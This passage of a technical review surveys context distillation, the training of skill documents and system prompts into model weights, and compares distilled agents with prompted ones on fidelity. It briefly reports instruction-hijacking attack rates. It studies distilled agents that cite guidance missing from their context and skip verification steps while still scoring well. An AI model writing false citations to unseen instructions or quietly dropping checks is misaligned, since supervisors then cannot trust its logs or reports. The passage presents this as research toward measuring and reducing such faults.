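Text-to-LoRA (2025) did this for short task descriptions, and Doc-to-LoRA did it for documents, mainly so that a model could answer questions about their contents. LatentSkill applies the idea to skills. Gist tokens, a related technique, compress a prompt into a few special tokens instead of weights. These tokens stay in the context, and their fixed number limits how much information they can hold.

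LatentSkill's hypernetwork G reads a skill document s and writes the two narrow matrices of an adapter, A and B, for seven weight matrices in every layer of Qwen3-8B. Each weight matrix W then becomes

W + (α/r) · BA

where r is the adapter's width, here 8, and α sets how strongly the skill acts. Training has two stages, and only G's weights change:

1. **Documents.** G reads one of about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub and writes an adapter. The model, with the adapter loaded, has to reproduce the document, or complete it if G saw only the beginning. The model never sees the document, so the information has to pass through the adapter.
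2. **Agent runs.** G reads a skill, and the model with the resulting adapter has to predict the actions that OpenAI's o3 took on tasks for that skill. There were 237 household runs and 500 search runs, covering eight skills.

The target actions come from o3, a stronger model, and not from Qwen3-8B with the document in its prompt, so this is not context distillation in the strict sense. The adapter can therefore outperform the prompted model. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, both in rooms from the game's training set and in new ones. It also gives the share of exactly correct answers on Search-QA, seven sets of questions that an agent answers with a search tool.

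| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% | 28.1% |
| Document in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% | 32.6% |
| Separately trained adapters | 45.7% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% | 35.6% |

The separate adapters were trained on the same o3 runs, divided among the skills, so the hypernetwork seems to benefit from what the skills have in common. The hypernetwork also cut input tokens by about 64% on ALFWorld compared with putting the skill document in the prompt. The skill is no longer readable text in the prompt, although *From LoRA to Language* (2026) recovered part of the instructions from some adapters. When attackers tried to hijack the agent's instructions, the success rate in familiar rooms fell from 52.9% to 8.6% for the prompted agent and from 74.3% to 38.6% for LatentSkill.

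The success rate depends heavily on the strength α. In familiar rooms, it rose from 43.6% at α = 0 to 74.3% at 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. The peak equals the score in the table, so the researchers seem to have chosen α on the same episodes they report. The table's 69.4% for new rooms is a fairer figure, since it is slightly below the best score in the sweep, 70.9%.

The gain also looks larger when the prompted baseline is weak. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, trained a similar hypernetwork and tested it on the same 274 ALFWorld episodes. Their prompted Qwen3-8B solved 75.9% of them, compared with about 54% for LatentSkill's prompted model and about 72% for LatentSkill's adapters. Among other things, Zhao and colleagues let the model reason at length before each action and kept the whole history in its context.

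Their own hypernetwork reached 93.4%. An ordinary adapter, trained on about 42,000 steps of ALFWorld play and run without a skill document, reached 91.2%, or six fewer successful episodes, so most of the improvement on this game can come from practice. Gains were smaller on SkillEval, a set of 100 more realistic agent tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 43.6 with no skill, 42.5 with the document and 48.9 with the generated adapter. The three scores for Qwen3.5-4B were within a point of each other.

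*SKILL2STEER* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether the content of a skill document affects the model's answers. Its hypernetwork produces a small correction to each layer's output instead of a change to the layer's weights, but it trains in much the same two stages. On single-step search questions, the model got 46.6% right with the correct skill document, 46.3% with a wrong one from the same field, and 47.9% with one from a different field. An average of nine compiled skills scored 47.1%. A random correction of the same size did no better than no correction, so the training helped, but the choice of document made no meaningful difference.

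The correction changed the model's habits. Without it, the model wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and answered before searching on 30.5% of questions. With it, the model wrote an average of 45 characters per step and searched first 99.9% of the time. Li and Chen conclude that the hypernetwork had learned one general way of acting, which almost any skill document would trigger. They found the same with ordinary adapters. LatentSkill reports measurements that fit this conclusion. Before the second training stage, its adapters for household skills and for search skills already had a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction, and the second stage brought them closer together.

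This seems to contradict Zhang and Qi, whose agent lost ten points with the wrong adapter. The tasks probably explain the difference, since one habit is enough for most search questions, while a GitLab pipeline and a changelog need different files and formats. Li and Chen tested one model on one kind of task, and they don't claim that the result holds where skills differ in factual content. The shop's damage claims depend on such content, so an engineer should run the same control by compiling an unrelated document and checking whether the score drops.

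### Withdrawing the document during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A skill document in the prompt helps the agent succeed, but an agent that always trains with the document can come to depend on it. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) kept all six of their skill files in the prompt throughout training on ALFWorld, and success fell by 12.3 points when they removed the files.

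Their remedy is to withdraw the files in stages. With N files and N_S stages, the agent may use at most

M(s) = ⌈ N · (N_S − s) / (N_S − 1) ⌉

files in stage s, where the brackets mean rounding up. Six files and three stages give limits of six, three and zero. Every ten training steps, the researchers measure how much the agent gains from the files on matching validation tasks. They drop any file that no longer helps and keep the most helpful ones up to the limit. Choosing the files at random instead left the agent at 62.9% without them, compared with 87.9% for the full method.

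A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way solved 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without the skill files and 86.3% with them. AgentOCR, a similar reinforcement learning method without skills, solved 78.2%. SkillRL, which keeps skills in the prompt after training, solved 82.4%, though it matched this method at about 90% when both used models with 7 billion parameters. The gain on Search-QA is less convincing. The average score rose from AgentOCR's 34.2% to 40.8%, but almost nine tenths of the gain came from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where the score rose from 24.0% to 63.7%. On the other six sets, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.

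In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) run tasks with and without the skill in the same update and use the difference to give extra credit for success without the skill. They report gains of 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 4.4 on WebShop, a simulated online store, over the best earlier method of this kind.

None of these methods trains the agent to match a prompted model. The reward measures only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent could learn a procedure that works but differs from the one in the document. In the shop example, an agent that skips the courier claim but still satisfies the customer might earn full reward, unless the scoring program checks for the claim.

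### Showing the skills only to the teacher

Skill-SD combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The student attempts tasks with a plain prompt. Another language model summarises each finished attempt as a short skill that covers what worked, what went wrong and which workflow to follow. The teacher is the same model with the best-scoring skill for that task in its prompt, and it computes probabilities for the actions the student has already taken. For each token that the student wrote, the distillation loss is

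ρ · ( e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ ), with ℓ = ln( q / p )

where q is the student's probability for the token and p is the teacher's. The factor ρ corrects for changes in the student since it wrote the attempt, and it starts at 1. In the earlier example of the $80 refund, the student gave "forward" 0.3 and "refund" 0.7, while the teacher gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.90 if the student wrote "forward" and 1.09 if it wrote "refund". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the average is 1.03, which is the reverse KL. The formula therefore estimates the reverse KL from the written tokens alone, without storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary over a long run.

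Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 90 AppWorld tasks and 96 Sokoban levels, then tested it on 57 tasks and 64 levels.

| Training method | AppWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Distillation only | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with skills in the student's prompt | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| Skill-SD | 64.9% | 62.5% |

Putting the skills in the student's prompt during training did more harm than good, since the agent had to work without them at test time. Skill-SD beat plain reinforcement learning by only eight AppWorld tasks and seven Sokoban levels, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The teacher also had to be updated as the student trained, because with a frozen teacher the scores were 49.1% and 50.0%, about the same as with reinforcement learning alone. When the teacher, rather than the student, wrote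 the attempts, training collapsed partway through.

Distillation by itself was weak here, although it had worked for Ye and colleagues on their version of Sokoban, where the prompted teacher already won about half of its games. A student that learns only from its teacher can't be expected to do much better than the teacher, so distillation alone needs a prompted model that can already do the task. Skill-SD's skills are also notes on particular training tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would teach a document written in advance.

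Later methods try to limit the effect of bad guidance from the teacher. *ToolOPD* (2026) describes two of them. SDAR strengthens distillation on tokens the teacher rates highly and weakens it where the teacher's low ratings seem unreliable. AgentOPSD combines the differences between teacher and student over a whole turn to estimate which decisions mattered.

### Picking the right adapter

With skill documents, the agent reads a list of names and descriptions and opens the file it needs. An adapter has no text for the agent to read, so the system needs another way to choose one for the task. Most of the experiments above avoid this problem. Zhang and Qi used the skill that the benchmark assigns to each task, LatentSkill's tests assume the correct adapter is chosen, and Zhao and colleagues looked up the adapter by the task type given in the game's files. A deployed system could keep the short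 descriptions in the prompt and load an adapter when the agent picks it, or it could automatically compare the request with each adapter. In *LoRAWeaver* (2026), several of the tested methods rank a pool of 48 adapters by their similarity to the input and blend the top ones.

Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, let an agent switch adapters during a task. Ge made altered versions of JSON (a data format) and Python (a programming language) by swapping symbols, and trained one adapter for each. Each of the 200 tasks required converting data into ordinary or altered JSON, then processing it with a program in ordinary or altered Python. The agent solved 116 tasks when it chose its own adapters, 101 when a fixed rule switched them by file type, and 64 with no adapter. With a single adapter trained on both altered versions, it solved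 none. That adapter did best in isolated tests of the altered versions, but the agent could no longer use ordinary Python and JSON with it.

Even so, the switching agent solved only 4 of the 50 tasks that needed both invented notations, although its scores on tasks with one notation suggested it would solve about 22. The experiment had one training run and two adapters, so it can't show how well an agent would choose among dozens. A model also normally stores its intermediate results for the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues note that changing the adapter can make those results unusable, which forces the model to process the conversation again.

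### Loading several skills at once

A customer might report a damaged parcel and ask to return another item in the same message, which would call for two skills. Skills written as text can be hard to combine too. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillFusion* that skills by different writers can contain incompatible requirements. Their program merges such skills into one document in advance, and at the largest sizes they tested, it succeeded more than 2.5 times as often as loading the skills unmerged. With text, an engineer can at least find the conflict by reading both documents.

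Two adapters can be combined by adding their updates, so that a layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) notes that adding independently trained updates causes interference. Adding similar adapters can also make the combined update too strong. LatentSkill's adapters for skills in the same field had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 after the first training stage, so the sum of two is nearly twice as large as either one. Doubling the adapter strength from 0.6 to 1.2 cut ALFWorld success from 74.3% to 22.9%, so an engineer who adds adapters has to scale them down.

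To avoid counting the shared part of two household skills twice, LatentSkill split the skills into components, compiled the general advice once, and added the parts specific to each skill. This solved 25 of 31 episodes of one task type, compared with 21 for the single matching skill and 20 for adding the two complete adapters, so the differences are only a few episodes.

Zhao and colleagues tested combinations on SkillEval tasks that need two or three skills. Joining the documents and compiling them into one adapter scored 50.9, stacking separately compiled adapters side by side in one wider adapter scored 47.0, and averaging them scored 44.3. But joining the documents requires a separate adapter for every combination. Twenty-one skills make 210 pairs, which is manageable for a hypernetwork that writes each adapter in one pass, but takes a lot of compute if each adapter needs its own examples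 and training run.

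## How closely the distilled model matches the prompted one

Most of the results so far measure how well a distilled model does its task. An operator who has already tested a prompted assistant also wants to know whether the distilled assistant behaves the same way, which is a question of fidelity. A model can score well and still have low fidelity. There are four ways to test for a match, each harder to pass than the one before it:

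1. **Equal scores.** Both models get the same share of questions right.
2. **Equal answers.** Both models give the same answer to each question.
3. **Equal probabilities.** Both models give each possible next token the same probability.
4. **Equal rule-following.** Both models obey each written rule equally often, on messages where that rule matters.

If the student and the prompted model gave equal probabilities on every possible input, they would follow the rules equally well. But researchers average the difference in probabilities over a sample of inputs as well as over tokens, so a rare rule counts for even less. Suppose again that the shop's prompted model answers a hazard report with the emergency number nine times in ten, and the unprompted model does so one time in a thousand. A student that never learned the hazard rule has a forward KL of about 5.9 nats at the first token of its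 reply to a hazard report. If one message in 1,000 reports a hazard and replies have sixty tokens, this failure adds about 0.0001 nats to the average KL per token.

### What equal scores can hide

In Ye and colleagues' medical test of Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted model scored 72.2% and the distilled model 76.7%. The paper reports only average accuracy, so we can't tell how often one model was right and the other wrong. It could be anywhere from 4.5% of the questions, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, to 51.1%, if they never missed the same question. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 38%.

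For two scores a and b that add up to more than 1, the largest possible disagreement is 2 − a − b. Two models that both score 75% could therefore disagree on up to half of the test questions. This formula doesn't count questions where both models choose different wrong answers.

Two runs of the same model can disagree, because sampling tokens can produce a different answer each time. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, two runs will differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 · 0.8 · 0.2). A fair test of whether the student matches the teacher would therefore compare how often the student and teacher disagree with how often two runs of the teacher disagree. Published studies of context distillation rarely report either number.

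A score is also only informative if the prompt made a difference to begin with. A more useful number is the share of the prompt's gain that the student keeps:

(distilled − unprompted) / (prompted − unprompted)

This is 0 for a student that learned nothing and 1 for a student that scores the same as the prompted model.

This problem is severe in *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues, 2024). They distilled sixteen labelled examples into small OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, then asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences. Most of the scores are between 40% and 66%, and guessing would give about 50%, though they describe the distilled and prompted accuracies as comparable. On the two datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller models gained accuracy from distillation, and the two larger ones lost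 between 3.6 and 8.4 points. The larger models had benefited most from the examples in their prompts, so they had more accuracy to lose.

### Ratings and scores from 2021 to 2024

Askell and colleagues had people chat with two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest reply. Raters preferred the prompted model to its distilled version about 53% of the time, a lead of about 21 Elo points. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. For 53% to be two standard errors above an even split, the same two models must be compared about 1,100 times, and the study's roughly 6,000 comparisons were spread across many pairs. Even an exact 50% would show only that raters liked the two models equally, not that the models gave similar replies.

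Askell and colleagues also measured toxicity by having models continue 1,000 text openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scoring the continuations with an automatic detector. Both the prompt and distillation reduced toxicity, by similar amounts for larger models. Both also slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the next word of a passage. They conclude that distillation did about as well as prompting on many, but not all, of their evaluations.

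The most varied early results come from Snell and colleagues, who distilled the task instructions and the written working for eight-digit sums described earlier, as well as a prompt containing worked examples of turning English questions into database queries. The instruction scores are ROUGE-L and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share of gain kept |
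|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for ten tasks | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 | 75% |
| Written working for 8-digit sums | 0 | 93 | 95 | 102% |
| Four database examples | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 | 80% |
| Eight database examples | 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 99% |

Instructions had the lowest share, which is discouraging for distilling system prompts. On the database task, distillation did better than fine-tuning directly on the examples, which scored 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight.

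The addition result came from a small model that did nothing else. Snell and colleagues also tried distilling addition into an 11-billion-parameter model that could handle many tasks. The teacher got 97% of sums right with written working, but distillation raised the student's accuracy without written working from 1% to only 17%. They mixed the 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 examples of other tasks to protect the model's existing abilities, which probably diluted the training on addition.

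In the same study, the researchers measured how much written explanations of why an answer is right or wrong helped the teacher on each of the ten tasks, and how much distilling those explanations helped the student. The two gains had a correlation of 0.75, so the student tended to benefit on the same tasks as the teacher, although it did not match the teacher exactly on each.

Results can also differ between two instructions of the same kind. Snell and colleagues had a model complete negative film reviews and scored how positive the endings were, from 0 to 1. With an instruction to end on a positive note, the prompted model scored 0.94 and the distilled model scored 0.96. With a neutral instruction, the prompted model scored 0.54, but distillation closed only a third of the gap, raising the student's score from 0.24 to 0.34.

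Bhargava and colleagues trained worked examples into a model's weights for six tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Averaged over three training runs, the trained model's accuracy came within 1.4% of the prompted model's on every test. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the examples had raised the original model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the original model would have come within 1.4% of the prompted one even without the training. The gap was wider for prompts that contained instructions, where the trained models came within 8% of the prompted ones on new questions.

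Bhargava and colleagues also baked in two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder, then asked 20 questions to test whether the model could report what the items said. With both items, the baked model scored 77.5% and the prompted one 80%. The gaps were larger with a single item. The baked model scored 55% against the prompted model's 65% for the arrest, and 57.5% against 70% for the release. One question is worth five points, so the 2.5-point gap with both items could easily be chance.

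### Why some prompts transfer better than others

How much of the prompted model's gain a student keeps seems to depend on how often the student already does what the prompt asks for. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) measured this in three models, testing each on the problems it had trained on. Students that started above 60% accuracy kept a large part of the gain with on-policy training, and more than they did with off-policy training. Students that started with low accuracy kept much less with on-policy training than with off-policy training.

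The paper's explanation is that students with low starting accuracy rarely produce the behaviour the text would bring out, so their own replies contain little of it for the teacher to reinforce. The earlier calculation for the emergency number is consistent with this. The shop might get a closer match by training the three-sentence rule on the student's own replies and the hazard rule on the teacher's. The evidence comes from problem-solving, though, so the shop would need to test this.

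### Comparing the probabilities

Bhargava and colleagues baked an "always sad" prompt into a model and compared the result with the prompted model. They took replies to questions the model hadn't trained on, calculated how likely each reply was under the baked and the prompted model, and measured the agreement with a statistic they call r². The body of the paper says r² rose from −16.24 before baking to 0.96 after it, but the caption of the matching figure says it rose from 0.69 to 0.98.

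They don't explain the difference, but they probably calculated two statistics. A squared correlation is always between 0 and 1, so it can't be −16.24. The coefficient of determination can be negative:

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is the log-likelihood of reply i under the prompted model, bᵢ is its log-likelihood under the other model, and ā is the average of the aᵢ. Suppose three replies have log-likelihoods of −20, −30 and −40 under the prompted model and −80, −90 and −100 under the unprompted model. The two sets rise and fall together, so the squared correlation is 1, but every value is 60 off and R² is −53. If this reading is right, 0.96 is the more demanding figure, because it requires the two models to agree on the actual likelihoods.

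Both final figures are high, but the test is fairly easy. Long replies have low likelihoods under any model, so some of the agreement comes from length alone. A sad persona also affects almost every sentence, whereas the $50 limit for the shop's assistant affects few replies, so the same statistic would hardly change if the model had failed to learn it.

Researchers can average KL divergence over tokens or add it up over a whole reply, and the choice can change which model appears to have diverged more. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) measured both for 27 adapters, comparing each adapted model with the original. The two measures ranked the adapters differently, with a rank correlation of −0.15. On a logic task, an adapter that gave five-token answers had the largest divergence per token in the study, 4.10 nats, or 20.6 nats per reply. A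 mathematics adapter had only 0.09 nats per token, but its replies averaged 553 tokens and its total was 40.4 nats.

The total KL divergence per reply is the more useful number for an operator because it limits how differently two models can behave. If the divergence between their replies to a message is D, Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any outcome, such as refunding the $80, can differ by at most √(D/2). To guarantee a difference of no more than five percentage points, D must be at most 0.005 nats, which is less than 0.0001 nats per token for a sixty-token reply. This limit is a worst case, so a model with a larger divergence might still handle refunds correctly. But most distilled models won't get D close to 0.005, so the operator has to count how often the model follows each rule.

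### Checking one rule at a time

Few researchers have measured a distilled model's behaviour rule by rule, and none of the studies here does so for a long system prompt. In the closest study, *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the effects of a harness into Qwen3.5-9B. A harness is the set of tools, instructions, stored notes and checking programs around an agent. As Qwen worked on a task, a stronger model that had the harness's guidance reviewed each response and corrected it where necessary. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on the corrected runs and tested it with one plain command-line tool. This method is close to context distillation, but the teacher is a different model that edits the student's responses.

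They wrote programs to detect 28 behaviours, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it. For each behaviour, they took the tasks where the original model showed it with the harness but not without it, and counted how often the distilled model showed it on the same tasks. The average was 82.3%, and individual behaviours ranged from 40% to 100%. The table groups the counts by type of task, alongside the success rates.

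| Tasks | Behaviours tested | Average recovered | Success without harness | Success with harness | Success after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 18 | 85% | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Chemical synthesis | 6 | 89% | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Simulated apps (AppWorld) | 4 | 58% | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |

The distilled model copied the harness's behaviour least closely on the simulated apps, but it also outscored the harnessed model by the widest margin there. In chemistry it recovered the most behaviours but scored eight points lower than the harnessed model. Three types of task are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that how well a model scores doesn't reliably indicate how closely it follows its rules.

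The missing behaviours were often checks. On the simulated apps, the distilled model retrieved every page of a list in 21 of 53 cases, and reread a record after changing it in 6 of 12. The shop's skill document ends with a similar step, checking that the order record shows the claim. An agent that skips this check will succeed most of the time, so its score may not drop much.

The 82.3% could understate or overstate how closely the distilled model matches the harnessed one. The researchers chose tasks where the harnessed model had shown the behaviour in one run. It might not do so in every run, so even a perfect copy could score below 100%. The count also leaves out cases where the distilled model does something the harnessed model would not have done, such as checking a record when nobody asked it to.

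Liu and colleagues also grouped their results by how deeply a company policy's conditions are nested, to show which rules the model retains. The results below are for Qwen3-32B after training on 30,000 solved examples and the extra material for each type of rule.

| Levels of nested conditions | Policy in the prompt | Policy trained in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% |

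The trained model's success on tasks stays within six points of the prompted model's at every level of nesting, but it does much worse on questions about what the policy contains. At three levels of nesting, the prompted model scored 76 out of 100 on these questions and the trained model scored 13. Increasing the number of solved training examples from 1,000 to 30,000 raised the trained model's task success from 16% to 47% but lowered its score on the questions from 59 to 13. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on solutions teaches the model to solve particular tasks more than to understand the rules behind them.

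A rule-by-rule comparison also has to record how well the prompted model follows its rules, because the prompted model is the standard for the distilled one. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that guided people through reflection exercises in a randomised trial with two different prompts. Rules that a program can check, such as limits on length and advice, changed the agent's behaviour. Rules about manner had less effect. The agent only partly followed instructions to validate what people said, and an instruction to challenge them made no difference. A student distilled from this agent would not have learned to challenge people, but it would still pass a test of whether it followed that rule as well as the agent did.

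Longer prompts make the problem worse. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, and used a program to check each rule. The share of essays that followed every rule fell as the number of rules grew. Even a model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in 90% of replies with 10 rules and in 20% with 160.

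That experiment involved no distilled models, but an engineer could apply its method to one by training the rules in, taking them out of the prompt and running the same checks. With 100 test messages per rule for each model, an engineer can't reliably tell 95% compliance from 90%, because the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. With 500, the gap is three standard errors. For the shop, that means about 500 test messages that report a hazard and another 500 that ask for a refund above $50.

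### Long conversations

A match on the first reply may not last through a long conversation, because the prompted model's behavior changes as the conversation goes on. Earlier research found that chat models drift away from an assigned persona over many turns, and suggested that their attention to the prompt weakens as more text follows it. Bhargava and colleagues ran the same test on their baked models and found that the prompted model's persona weakened, while the baked model's stayed nearly constant.

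The distilled model resembled the prompted one less as conversations grew longer. Most operators would want this difference, but it makes fidelity harder to define. If a shop's prompted assistant keeps its replies to three sentences at the start but writes five by the fortieth message, the shop wants the distilled model to copy the early behaviour. An engineer should therefore test both models early and late in a conversation, and judge the distilled one against the prompted model's first few replies.

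The distilled model's steadiness over long conversations was a side effect of the training. Bhargava and colleagues trained on replies to single questions, so the loss didn't measure behavior in long conversations. They tested personas and instructions that affect nearly every reply, so we don't know whether a rule that applies to one message in forty would hold as well.

Systems can also lose instructions abruptly. When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether the summaries keep side constraints, which are conditions on how the model should do its work. With a standard compaction prompt, one model's summaries kept 1.3% of them and another's kept 3.3%. Explicitly telling the models to preserve constraints raised these figures to 24.8% and 37.6%. A model that received the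 constraint again after compaction could follow it, so the problem was that the summary had left it out.

Compaction shouldn't remove a system prompt that the operator sends again with every request, but it may remove an instruction given partway through a conversation. It can't remove anything from a model's weights, which is a reason to train in rules that must always hold. No one seems to have tested this with a distilled model.

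### Effects outside the prompt's purpose

Bhargava and colleagues ran each of their six baked models on all six benchmarks to look for damage to other abilities, and the largest loss in the 36 tests was 3.4%. They describe these as tests on other benchmarks, but the 36 must include each model's own benchmark, which leaves 30 tests on other benchmarks. They expected some loss, since a model with examples for one task baked in resembles a model with irrelevant text in its prompt. All six benchmarks measure accuracy on reasoning, coding or general knowledge, so a change in tone or in willingness to follow instructions would not show up.

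Davion and Rui distilled Qwen2.5-7B on-policy, with a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher saw a worked solution to each question, feedback on an earlier attempt, or the question in different words. These texts came from three sources, and the three datasets covered logic, questions that need several facts, and mathematics. Davion and Rui trained one adapter for each combination of text type, source and dataset, 27 in all, and ran each adapter on five tests of general ability.

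The average over the five tests never fell by more than 3.0 points, but scores dropped by up to 8.3 points on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, and by up to 6.1 on HumanEval, a coding test. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.21 points. A drop of 8.3 points on one test lowers the five-test average by only 1.7, so the average can change little even when the score on one test falls a lot.

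A loss in instruction-following matters especially for context distillation, because most operators will still put some instructions in the prompt. If the shop trains its three rules into the model and then adds a line to the prompt about a courier strike, the assistant must still act on that line.

The size of the loss is hard to predict from other measurements. An adapter's gain on its own task was almost uncorrelated with its loss elsewhere (−0.05). Total divergence from the original model per reply was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.48, compared with −0.19 for divergence per token. Davion and Rui trained only one adapter for each combination. Their teacher also saw a different text for every question, so a fixed system prompt might cause more or less damage.

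Other studies, including the IF-Eval tests by Ye and colleagues, found smaller effects on instruction-following. Liu and colleagues found no clear change after training in a policy, with scores of 43% to 47%, compared with 44% for the original model. When Snell and colleagues mixed other tasks into their addition training, the score on those tasks rose from 57 to 58. The damage seems to depend on the details of the training, so an engineer has to measure it for each adapter.

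Training a text into a model can also change how it responds to related inputs that the text should not affect. Snell and colleagues edited single facts with a prompt that stated the new fact and told the model not to change unrelated ones. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the original model preferred the correct answer 80% of the time, the prompted model 58%, and the distilled model 48%. On rephrased questions about the edited fact, the distilled model scored 79% and the prompted model 73%. The distilled model therefore applied the new fact slightly more often than the prompted model did, but was worse at leaving other facts unchanged.

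The experiment concerns facts, but its instruction to leave other facts alone sets a scope, as many rules in system prompts do. The shop's refund limit applies only to refunds, and a distilled assistant might start sending $80 exchanges to a human too. Bhargava and colleagues noticed a related effect in early tests, where models were more likely to bring up news recently baked into their weights without being asked. Testing only messages the rule covers would miss both problems, so the shop should also send its assistant exchanges, repairs and price questions above $50, and compare the replies with those of the prompted model.

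## Models that cite instructions they cannot see

A distilled agent can do the right thing but cite a reason that nobody can check against its prompt. Suppose a shop trains its procedure for damaged deliveries into an agent's weights, and the agent writes in its log, "According to the damage procedure, I should ask for a photo first." Asking for a photo is correct, but the procedure is no longer in the agent's prompt, so a supervisor who looks for it there won't find it.

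Off-policy distillation produces this habit in four steps:

1. The teacher attempts a task with the skill document in its prompt. In one grid puzzle, it noticed that a file was missing and wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it."
2. The attempt succeeds, so the engineer keeps it for training.
3. The engineer deletes the document from the input but leaves the teacher's words as they were.
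4. Training makes all of those words more likely, including "According to the task guidance", after an input that contains no guidance.

The teacher can see the instructions it cites, but the student learns to write the same citations without seeing any instructions, when the citations are false. Liu and colleagues call this fault context misalignment in a November 2026 study of vision-language agents. A student trained only on final labels, such as two-letter language codes, can't pick it up because the labels contain no reference to the instructions. Agents are more exposed because they usually also train on the reasoning before each action.

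### What counts as a missing source

Liu and colleagues count a statement as misaligned if it explicitly refers to guidance or another source that doesn't appear, literally or in equivalent form, in the text the model can see. For example, "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" counts when there is no guide in that text, but "I should open the container" doesn't, because it is only a plan. Wrong actions, plans the model makes up itself, and well-known methods such as breadth-first search don't count either. A named strategy such as "Destination First Policy" does count if only the deleted document could have supplied the name.

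Another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, was the auditor. It first judged each of the teacher's runs without the skill document. If it found a reference with no source, it judged the run again with the document restored, and the reference counted only if the document supported it. The auditor made each judgement in two separate calls, and a third call settled disagreements. For the trained agents' test runs, the auditor saw only what the agent had seen.

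People reviewed 260 of the passages Kimi had flagged and agreed with Kimi on 255. To look for references Kimi had missed, GPT-6.1 Sol reread 1,245 test runs that Kimi had passed. It flagged five, and people agreed with all five flags. This check can't catch a reference that both models overlooked, but it suggests that misses are rare.

The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and each served as its own teacher. They played ALFWorld, shopped in WebShop and solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The students had no document at test time. The table gives the share of runs with at least one reference to a missing source.

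| Benchmark | Model | Teacher's successful runs | Student, all weights trained | Student, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4B | 34.0% | 16.1% | 16.4% |
| ALFWorld | 9B | 40.3% | 33.9% | 28.8% |
| WebShop | 4B | 64.8% | 46.0% | 79.8% |
| WebShop | 9B | 18.3% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 4B | 43.9% | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 9B | 75.4% | 37.3% | 43.5% |

Before training, models that were given no document cited one at most 1.5% of the time. Students usually cited missing sources less often than their teachers did, but on WebShop the small model's adapter cited them more often. Model size doesn't predict the rate.

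One faulty sentence is enough to mark a whole run, so the share of faulty sentences is smaller than the share of marked runs. The small teacher's 497 successful WebShop runs contain about 73,000 sentences of reasoning, and only about 1% of them cite the skill in a way that makes no sense without it. That 1% was still enough to make the student refer to something missing in nearly half of its test runs.

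### Why the simple remedies fail

An engineer could ask the teacher not to mention the document. Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, and the share of runs with a lost reference rose from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some of the teacher's reasoning cited the ban itself, as in "The system instructions say not to mention the skill". The engineer deletes the ban along with the document, so these references lose their source too. The share also rose, from 31.6% to 41.7%, on the 465 tasks that the teacher solved both with and without the ban, so a change in which tasks it solved doesn't explain the increase. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the new references were to the ban.

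Better instructions may work in other settings. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas from published papers, found the same leak when the teacher's prompt contained hidden notes. Without instructions or structural tags, the teacher copied freely from the notes, but several of the strategies tested brought the leak close to zero.

Filtering by keyword is another option. *GATES* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about a document that it won't have later, and leaves out any teacher answer that mentions the document. For skills, this could discard most of the data, since only 175 of the small model's 497 successful WebShop runs contained no lost references.

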